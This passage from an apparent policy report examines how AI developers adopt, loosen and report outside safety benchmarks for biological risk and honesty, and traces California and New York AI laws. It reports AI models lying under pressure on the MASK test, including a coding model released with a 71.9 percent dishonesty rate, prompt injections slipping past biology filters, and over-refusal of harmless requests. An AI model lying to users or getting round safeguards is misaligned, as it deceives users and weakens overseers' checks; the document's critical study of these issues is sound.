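| ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench | 50 | 79 (experts) |
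| BioLP-bench | 20 | 38.4 (experts) |
| Cybench | 30 | 35 (best model) |
| MASK, an honesty test | under 50 | – |

xAI would consider safeguards "adequate only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". Experts or existing models had already scored above every limit on a dangerous ability, so xAI presumably meant to test Grok with its safeguards on. A model that refuses to answer earns no points. Such limits would also have given the company a reason to try unlearning.

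xAI promised a new version within three months and took six. The final framework, which xAI (2025) published on 20 August, still named WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test but set no limit for either. It had only two numerical conditions for releasing a model. One was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries", measured with biology and chemistry questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio. The other was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

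Dropping the limits on knowledge was defensible, because a model that knows virology but reliably refuses dangerous requests may be safe to release. But it also meant that xAI's rules no longer capped a model's score on WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test.

### The limit on MASK

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). Hendrycks, the Center's director, has also advised xAI, so xAI's use of MASK is weak evidence that companies choose outside tests for their frameworks on merit.

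MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. For example, a tester might tell a model to act as the press officer of a company that has recalled a product. If the model tells a journalist that there was no recall but says in a separate, neutral conversation that there was, it has lied. xAI calculates

P(lie) = (questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it) / (all questions).

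MASK doesn't count a model as lying if it dodges a question, or if its answers to neutral prompts vary so much that it has no consistent belief. A model could lie on 499 of MASK's 1,000 questions and stay within xAI's limit. xAI doesn't explain in its framework why it set the limit at half.

| Model | Date of report | Dishonesty rate (%) | Version of MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43 | Original |
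| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9 | Original |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 46 and 49 | Original |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27 | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67 | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90 | MASK-Rectified |

Within a week, xAI released a model that exceeded the limit. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for the model, a fast one built for coding agents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, criticizes the company's apparent view that the limit did not cover coding agents, because the limit applied "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". Exempting coding agents is also odd because they can run commands on a user's computer, so losing control of one could do more damage than losing control of a chatbot. The post also calls the limits themselves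 "near-meaningless" because meeting them would provide little evidence of safety.

Grok 4.1 narrowly met the 50 percent limit on lying. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a rate of 49 percent for the version that reasons before answering and 46 percent for the version that doesn't. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the 49 percent result is within one standard error of the limit and can't be statistically distinguished from it. Both rates are higher than Grok 4's.

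The limit on restricted queries was just as loose. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry requests, both below the limit of 1 in 20. When the requests included a prompt injection, the filter missed 20 percent in biology and 12 percent in chemistry. The model might have refused some of the requests that got through, so the answer rate could have been lower. But xAI's framework didn't specify whether the limit applied to attacks or only to plain requests.

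### How the MASK limit disappeared

In the December version of its framework, xAI (2025) kept both limits but was vaguer about the other tests than in the February draft. It wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend on how a model performs on relevant benchmarks".

xAI then changed the test. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27 percent on "a modified version" of MASK and compares it with 43 percent for Grok 4, the figure xAI had published for the original test. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, the company used MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this change, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying, and the model in the press-officer example was arguably playing a role. But xAI's reports don't give any model's score under both grading methods, so outsiders can't tell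 how much of the fall from 49 percent to below 2 percent came from greater honesty and how much from more lenient grading.

In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical limits and doesn't name MASK, WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test. The company now uses "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In July, it described Grok 4.5's result on MASK-Rectified as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

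The Grok 4.6 report states that the model's dangerous knowledge is below the framework's safety thresholds, but the June framework it cites contains no figures, so readers can't tell what score xAI would now consider too high. Grok 4.6 scored far above the example limits in the framework's first draft on the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP's biology questions. xAI ran both tests with its safeguards off, however, so the scores don't prove that the model would have failed under the draft.

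MASK was therefore formally a binding benchmark for about ten months. In that time xAI released one model that exceeded the limit, and there is no public evidence that the limit delayed any other model.

xAI does claim that test results changed its safeguards. After listing Grok 4.1's scores on WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and other tests, the company wrote that it had added filters for restricted biology and chemistry "in response to these results". No other developer discussed here draws so direct a link. The timing counts against it, though, since xAI had described such filters in its August framework, three months before the Grok 4.1 report. The Grok 4.20 report repeats the sentence almost word for word and still calls the filters "initial mitigations". Grok 4's scores may have prompted the first filters, but the later reports can't show it.

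### Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model, including better security against hackers. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and use them.

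Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports evidence from many tests, including trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, probing by experts, long virology tasks, virology questions with images, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench came from outside the company, and the virology questions with images appear to be SecureBio's.

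Anthropic didn't present any one of these scores as decisive. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". In a press report copied at Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Opus 4 had advised novices better than earlier models did in internal testing. "Our modeling suggests that this might be possible," he said of someone making a virus like the one that causes COVID.

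A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI reviewed the biological testing of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and found that around 40 percent of Anthropic's evaluations were benchmarks, meaning closed-ended questions with automatic grading. At most, then, about four of the ten could have been outside benchmarks.

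The other evaluations were probably closer to the real danger, but they are harder for readers to check. In the acquisition trial, Anthropic compared people who tried to plan with the model's help to people who had only the internet. According to Ho and Berg, the internet group scored 25 percent, and the threshold for significant extra risk appeared to be five times that. That would be 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100, and Anthropic hadn't published the range or the marking scheme.

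If Opus 4 had scored near chance on the virology questions, Anthropic could have argued easily and credibly that the model couldn't help an attacker much. Its high scores ruled out that argument, so the outside tests may have contributed to the decision. But Anthropic's own trials and expert testing could have led it to the same result.

### Why a high score settles little

Benchmarks made up about 50 percent of OpenAI's biological evaluations and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are based on few tests, such as the four evaluations OpenAI reported for its o3 and o4-mini models, and don't show how much weight the companies gave each one. The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP. Judged by adoption, the nonprofits have done very well.

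Ho and Berg think the scores can prove less. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test by far the most informative of the three benchmarks because it focuses on practical virology. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and an attacker could look up the correct method. Anyone can check the reasons for their ranking, but it isn't fully independent, since Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe, who helped build the virology test, gave feedback on the article.

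Their central argument matches the warning from WMDP's builders that, while a low score is reassuring, it is unclear how much danger a high score indicates, because an attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill as well as advice.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that before testing a new model, its developer sees a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. Suppose also that 95 percent of dangerous models would score high on the test, and that 30 percent of harmless ones would too. Then

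P(dangerous | high score) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8) ≈ 44%

P(dangerous | low score) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.8) ≈ 2%.

A low score makes it almost certain that the model is harmless, but a high score leaves the odds that it is dangerous close to even. As models improve, more of the harmless ones also score high. If 90 percent of them do, a high score raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 to 21 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern holds for any test of knowledge that an attacker needs but that isn't enough on its own. WMDP and LAB-Bench were already largely saturated by June 2025.

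Sceptics object that making a pathogen takes physical skill that people learn only by doing, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Quiz results can't settle either objection. Ho and Berg think both have some force, but reply that expert virologists don't rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

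Trials in which novices do real laboratory work with and without a model would be better evidence than a quiz, but they would cost far more and could still mislead. They may overstate the danger if they supply a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, or understate it if they last only a few weeks, because a real attacker might work for years.

Ho and Berg conclude that the existing tests don't provide strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still find Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger protections largely justified, because Anthropic had asked whether it could rule the danger out, and it couldn't do that with ambiguous evidence. If its policy had required proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, the same evidence would have supported releasing the model with weaker protections.

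Under a policy of this kind, a company that tests thoroughly will find results it can't explain away, and it would have nothing to rule out if it didn't test. Ho and Berg note that developers have an incentive to test too little, and at the time they found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A nonprofit can weaken that incentive by getting its test run on every company's models, but only if outsiders can run the test.

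### From ASL-3 to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has since defined two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of its policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

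In early 2026, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and reached the same judgement about Claude Mythos 5.1. It put all three below CB-2. A higher score on the Virology Capabilities Test can no longer change much at Anthropic, because the company already assumes its strongest models have the ability the test helps to detect.

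CB-2 is harder to test with a quiz. SecureBio compared models with ordinary specialists, but CB-2 requires comparing them with the world's best scientists on work nobody has done before. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by the outside group MCNAIR, found that Anthropic's decision on that model depended mostly on evaluations run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from May. MCNAIR wants third parties to build CB-2 tests, which would give nonprofits a new opportunity, but they would have to recruit some of the scarcest experts in biology.

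Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of a digest of its Mythos Preview report. It later reworded its CB-2 threshold. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance.

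According to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of Anthropic's report, the company judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It would have been harder to place such a model below the threshold under the earlier wording.

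### OpenAI's "High" level and Google's alert threshold

OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is called High. A model at this level could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest. The company's safeguards include training the models to behave safely, scanning some conversations to block dangerous answers, and reserving the most sensitive biological abilities for trusted users.

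When OpenAI treats even its cheapest new model as High, another high score on SecureBio's virology questions doesn't change the model's safeguards. A low score might have more effect if it led OpenAI to decide that a small model didn't need them.

Google instead sets an alert threshold below the capability that it considers dangerous, and reaching it is supposed to give staff time to investigate and prepare safeguards. This is a sensible use of a benchmark, given Ho and Berg's argument. A score below the threshold is reassuring, and a score above it leads to closer study before anyone decides that the model is dangerous. Google also relied on benchmarks for the largest share of its biological evaluations, so outside tests had the most opportunity to influence decisions there. Even so, crossing the threshold commits Google only to investigate further, and its later decision about safeguards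 depends on what it finds.

### Whether the tests caused the safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse while their models' scores on outside tests rose. More capable models would explain both changes, because a better model scores higher on SecureBio's questions, does better in the company's own trials and worries its staff more. New laws requiring safety frameworks gave companies another reason to act during this period.

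Companies with similar scores have classified their models' biological risk differently, which suggests that the scores alone don't drive these decisions. Grok 4.6 scored about three times the average for expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and xAI concluded that the model offered "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Anthropic and OpenAI classify their models by how much they could help people with much less training. A model could help a novice a great deal but a trained virologist very little, so a company can reach either conclusion from the same score by choosing which group to consider.

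There would be stronger evidence that outside tests change company decisions if a company strengthened its safeguards after a model showed little dangerous ability in the company's own trials but scored high on an outside test. The outside score would then explain much of the decision. No published case fits that description. The case closest to a clean experiment is Grok Code Fast 1. xAI set a limit in advance for the model's score on an outside test, then released the model after it scored more than 20 points above that limit.

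## How developers keep control over what is measured and published

Outsiders know that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on lying only because xAI published the score. A developer can withhold a score, publish it late, change the test, describe the test too briefly for anyone to interpret the score, or write its own test. These choices can remove much of a nonprofit benchmark's influence even if the developer never refuses to use it.

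### Grok 4's missing report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model report and didn't answer questions from *Fortune* about whether one existed, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). At the Seoul summit fourteen months earlier, the company had promised to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks. Google and OpenAI had also drawn criticism in 2025 for releasing models before the accompanying reports.

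Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI didn't publish the scores at launch, even though Hendrycks, its adviser, ran a nonprofit that built such tests.

The Grok 4 report that the Future of Life Institute later linked to is dated 20 August, more than a month after the model's public launch, so nobody outside the company could have cited the model's high biology scores to argue for stronger safeguards before release.

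The criticism may have led xAI to publish sooner. But xAI published its final safety framework on the same day, and it may have planned to release the two documents together.

### What model reports leave out

A score in a model report can still be hard to interpret. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Several of these researchers worked at METR or SecureBio, so nonprofits that build tests were now also setting a standard for how companies describe them. The checklist covers details including the number of questions, the grading, the safeguards active during the test, the human baseline and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for grading by people and those for grading by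 a model.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. The table counts the criteria that each report met at least partly. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it shows only the tests that each developer documented best.

| Model report | Test | Criteria met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
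| o3 (OpenAI) | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | LAB-Bench questions | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | SecureBio's VMQA, and WMDP | 5 of 19 | 26% |

These were among the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published too little for a useful comparison, or nothing at all.

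The three developers could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one developer, and eight of those were met in full. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions or the experts' average score, were already in the benchmark's original paper, so cost can't explain why developers left those out.

None of the three met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, didn't fully describe how they had prompted the model or what tools it had, and didn't specify which results would have changed their conclusion about the model's danger. The last omission matters most for a benchmark's influence, because outsiders can't show that a company ignored a worrying score if it never said what score would worry it. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold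 for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would combine the results into a decision.

OpenAI's virology result for o3 shows that the choice of test format can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that its models had stopped improving at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in its harder, all-or-nothing format, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. SecureBio published its recommendation to use that format only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI wasn't avoiding it. OpenAI had also made another test, ProtocolQA, harder and explained that change clearly.

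Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out the human baselines. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison favors the model on virology because the experts had taken the all-or-nothing version of the test. Google also ran only five of the tasks in METR's RE-Bench. According to the Future of Life Institute, it omitted two others because of security concerns about internet access. The precaution is sensible, but Google's average isn't comparable with one from the full set.

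Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for plans. With so few questions, the standard error of a score can be almost 9 percentage points.

The reviewers had helped write the checklist, and they applied it to reports that predated it. To limit bias, they sent their findings to the companies for comment, and two of them assessed most tests separately, though only one person made the first assessment of Google's report. The comparison is more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought model reports were becoming more detailed.

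### OpenAI's own biology tests

A developer can write its own test instead of altering someone else's, and about half the people who write new benchmarks already work in industry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts biology tests into three groups: those for assessing whether a model has reached the High level, those for assessing whether it has reached Critical (the next level up), and "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out three tests that Turner hadn't seen before.

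Bio-Probe tests how well a model can estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and haven't yet made public. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein will be, and grades accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI built both. The third test, from Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work. The model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, run the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data with no human help once it has started.

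These tests have advantages over the nonprofits' quizzes. A model can't have memorised experimental results that nobody has published. OpenAI's stated reason for EUREKA-Bench is also plausible: scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate, and a multiple-choice quiz can't measure that creativity.

Outsiders can't run Bio-Probe on another company's model. With 21 results, a few lucky estimates could also noticeably change the score. OpenAI calls all three tests exploratory and says it has no indicative threshold for what would be concerning on the Sequitur test. When a test has no such threshold, a developer can publish almost any result without having to act on it.

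OpenAI also let two experts in pandemic science question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards. OpenAI quoted their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats, but kept the details within the testing group. The secrecy is reasonable because publishing the details could have been dangerous, but it means readers have to trust OpenAI's account of what the experts found.

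OpenAI's stated reasons explain why it added these tests, but there is no good evidence that it removed any of the nonprofits' tests. Turner set out to describe only what was new, so the absence of an older test from Turner's article doesn't mean that OpenAI had dropped it. On 30 October 2026, less than three weeks before the GPT-6.2 report, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed open-ended ProtocolQA and Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting, along with OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench and newer tasks, such as predicting whether coronaviruses can enter cells. WMDP isn't on that list by name, but OpenAI hadn't reported it for GPT-5 either.

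The older tests have probably lost influence anyway. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the report, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that results since the previous model had slipped slightly on the High-level biology tests and improved a little on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI still rated the new models High. Whether they are Critical remains uncertain. Mowshowitz doubted it but wouldn't rule it out, and SecureBio's virology questions weren't designed to settle that.

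Outside biology safety, OpenAI has also justified a test of its own by pointing to a supposed gap in existing ones. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI argued that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. The same announcement described how GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore built the test, ran it and made the models being tested.

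### Humanity's First Exam

Google has gone further by using a benchmark to redefine the problem. Kelly and colleagues at three divisions of Google published Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. They argue that standard benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do and hide how often it fails at easy things, such as counting the mugs without steam rising from them in a photograph.

The exam consists of new questions that test the basic skills involved in embarrassing AI mistakes people had shared on social media. Each question had to be simple to explain and easy for people, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The final version has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related questions.

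The scoring rewards consistency. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the questions in a family. Suppose that a family counts only if a model gives 16 correct answers, four to each of the four questions. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors were spread at random, it would pass

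0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61 percent

of families. The real figure is much higher, which suggests that the errors cluster on particular questions. Most of them involved visual perception.

Customers who want to automate their work have good reason to care about this weakness, but it has little to do with epidemics or weapons. When a developer with Google's reach calls something a blind spot in AI testing, researchers and journalists are likely to examine it. A small nonprofit can't easily draw as much attention to a different blind spot.

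Google also controls the benchmark. The leaderboard is on Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, and only about 20 percent of the questions are public. SecureBio keeps its virology questions private too, but it doesn't sell any of the models being ranked. There is no evidence that Google chose questions that favour its own models, but its competitors can't check most of them.

### Outsiders who publish the scores themselves

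A nonprofit can get round much of this by running its own test and publishing the results. SecureBio does so with BioTIER, which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) introduced in *BioTIER*. The test measures what a model refuses to answer instead of what it knows. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

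- 249 on the most dangerous topics, such as getting hold of live pathogens, which a model should refuse to discuss with ordinary users
- 149 on research with notable potential for misuse, which a model should discuss only with verified researchers
- 144 on harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects, which a model should always answer

The first two sets of prompts measure how often a model refuses, and the third measures how often it answers. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent for refusing and zero for answering, so a developer can't score well on both by blocking all of biology. The prompts also vary in tone, length and detail, so a filter that reacts only to alarming words should do badly.

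Model reports describe safeguards at or before launch, but companies keep adjusting those safeguards afterward. SecureBio has therefore regularly rerun BioTIER on models from ten developers since October 2026. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes two changes from the first month of reruns and an earlier one that the team noticed while writing the BioTIER paper.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
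|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (earlier reruns) | 46 → 74 | steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (29 October to 5 November) | about 99, steady | 37.3 → 56.7 |
| Grok 4.7 (early October to early November) | 88.5 → about 80 | slight rise, to near 99 |

All three changes are too large to be due to chance, since the standard error is at most 2.5 points on the refusal score and about 4 points on the other score. In each case, the difference came mainly from filters that block a request before the model answers, so the companies had probably changed the filters rather than the models. Anyone relying on the launch report for any of these models would have misjudged its safeguards.

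BioTIER asks its questions directly, so a high refusal score is weak evidence that a model would refuse an attacker with a good jailbreak. SecureBio offers developers the prompts for testing before release, and a company could tune its filters to them without becoming much safer in general. SecureBio also decides which questions are dangerous, and companies may reasonably disagree. xAI argued in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that refusing useful biological work is as serious a risk as helping someone misuse it. On that view, Grok 4.7's lower refusal score might be an acceptable tradeoff.

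xAI wrote that post to publicise an outside test on which its model had done well. LatchBio, a biology software company, had tested whether AI agents could spot hazards hidden in ordinary-looking research tasks. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the 46 hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, and xAI stressed that no other model had scored above 50 percent on both measures. The model therefore failed to refuse about four in ten hazardous tasks, and with only 46 of them the standard error could be as much as 7 points. A developer can't stop an outsider from publishing a score, but it can still choose which outside scores its customers hear about.

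### Access, money and blocked questions

BioTIER is unusually easy for an outsider to run, because SecureBio can use a model as any customer would and count a blocked question as a result. In a test of knowledge, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a blocked question is lost data, so the tester needs the developer to switch off its filters.

OpenAI has disabled its biology filters for SecureBio several times, including for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and for an earlier assessment in April 2026, for which SecureBio had only one week of access. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio published that figure itself, so it would have been public even if OpenAI had left every virology score out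 of its own report.

The score excludes any questions that the model refused to answer. This is fair if those questions are about as hard as the rest, but it could be misleading if the model refuses mostly the hard ones. SecureBio is free to publish what it finds, but it depends on OpenAI for access, which the company could decline to give next time.

The work also takes a growing staff. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025. A group that can write one good benchmark may not be able to run it on every new model.

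Rating companies takes less work, because the raters can rely largely on documents that the companies have already published. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that no major developer was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI, although it credited OpenAI and Anthropic with greater openness, according to Nolan. The Institute's later comparison of eight developers shows that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reported tests of whether their models could carry out AI research on their own. But raters who work from model reports can't distinguish a test that a company never ran from one that it kept private.

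### Whether companies responded

There is little evidence that this publicity has changed what companies do. The timing of the Grok 4 report is ambiguous, and neither Nolan nor the Future of Life Institute identifies a company that changed its testing because of a rating.

BioTIER has recorded changes in conduct, but this doesn't show that it caused them. SecureBio announced its charts of scores over time on 12 November 2026, after the changes to Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so neither company can have been reacting to the charts. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had reported that it was still working to reduce wrongly blocked requests, which it also had commercial reasons to do. The earlier BioTIER paper could have influenced either company, but SecureBio doesn't claim that it did, and Grok 4.7 moved away from the paper's recommendation on dangerous prompts.

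The clearest case of a developer responding to an outside test followed a private warning. In late October 2026, SecureBio told OpenAI that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its filters off, refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. The public learned of the problem on 2 December, two weeks after the model's release.

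## Comparison with lobbying for laws

Developers can lawfully ignore a benchmark but not a statute, so some AI-safety groups have campaigned for laws. One is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's sister organisation for political advocacy. In 2024, the year the Center released WMDP, the Action Fund backed a California bill that would have required tests for dangerous capabilities.

### SB 1047 and the veto

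State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, lists the sponsors as the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode AI.

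The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance.

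If a model did serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Bustamante. In August, on industry advice, Wiener removed a proposed state agency and the penalty for perjury from the bill. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9. OpenAI still warned that businesses might leave California, and Nancy Pelosi, one of the state's most powerful members of Congress, urged Governor Gavin Newsom not to sign, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

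The governor's objection was partly about measurement. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on "the system's actual risks". He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. Better tests could supply some of that evidence, though WMDP had already been public for more than six months. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, which no test of the model alone can show. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, and complained that the governor hadn't raised these points while the bill could still be changed.

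### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations, and Wiener used them in a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside testers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

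New York's RAISE Act followed. Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing its text with SB 53's, word for word. She signed the Act in December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to the California law. The main differences, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), are that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and lets its financial regulator write further rules.

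| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Broad power for the state to write rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

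SB 53 lost several provisions in the legislature. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Meta's approval of the result, and Anthropic had also supported the bill. The law's findings, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mostly required those companies to continue what they were doing.

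Illinois brought audits back in a similar law, which its governor signed in July 2026. It was the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the audits check whether a developer complies with the law and don't start until January 2028. That will be almost four years after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

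### The federal proposals of December 2026

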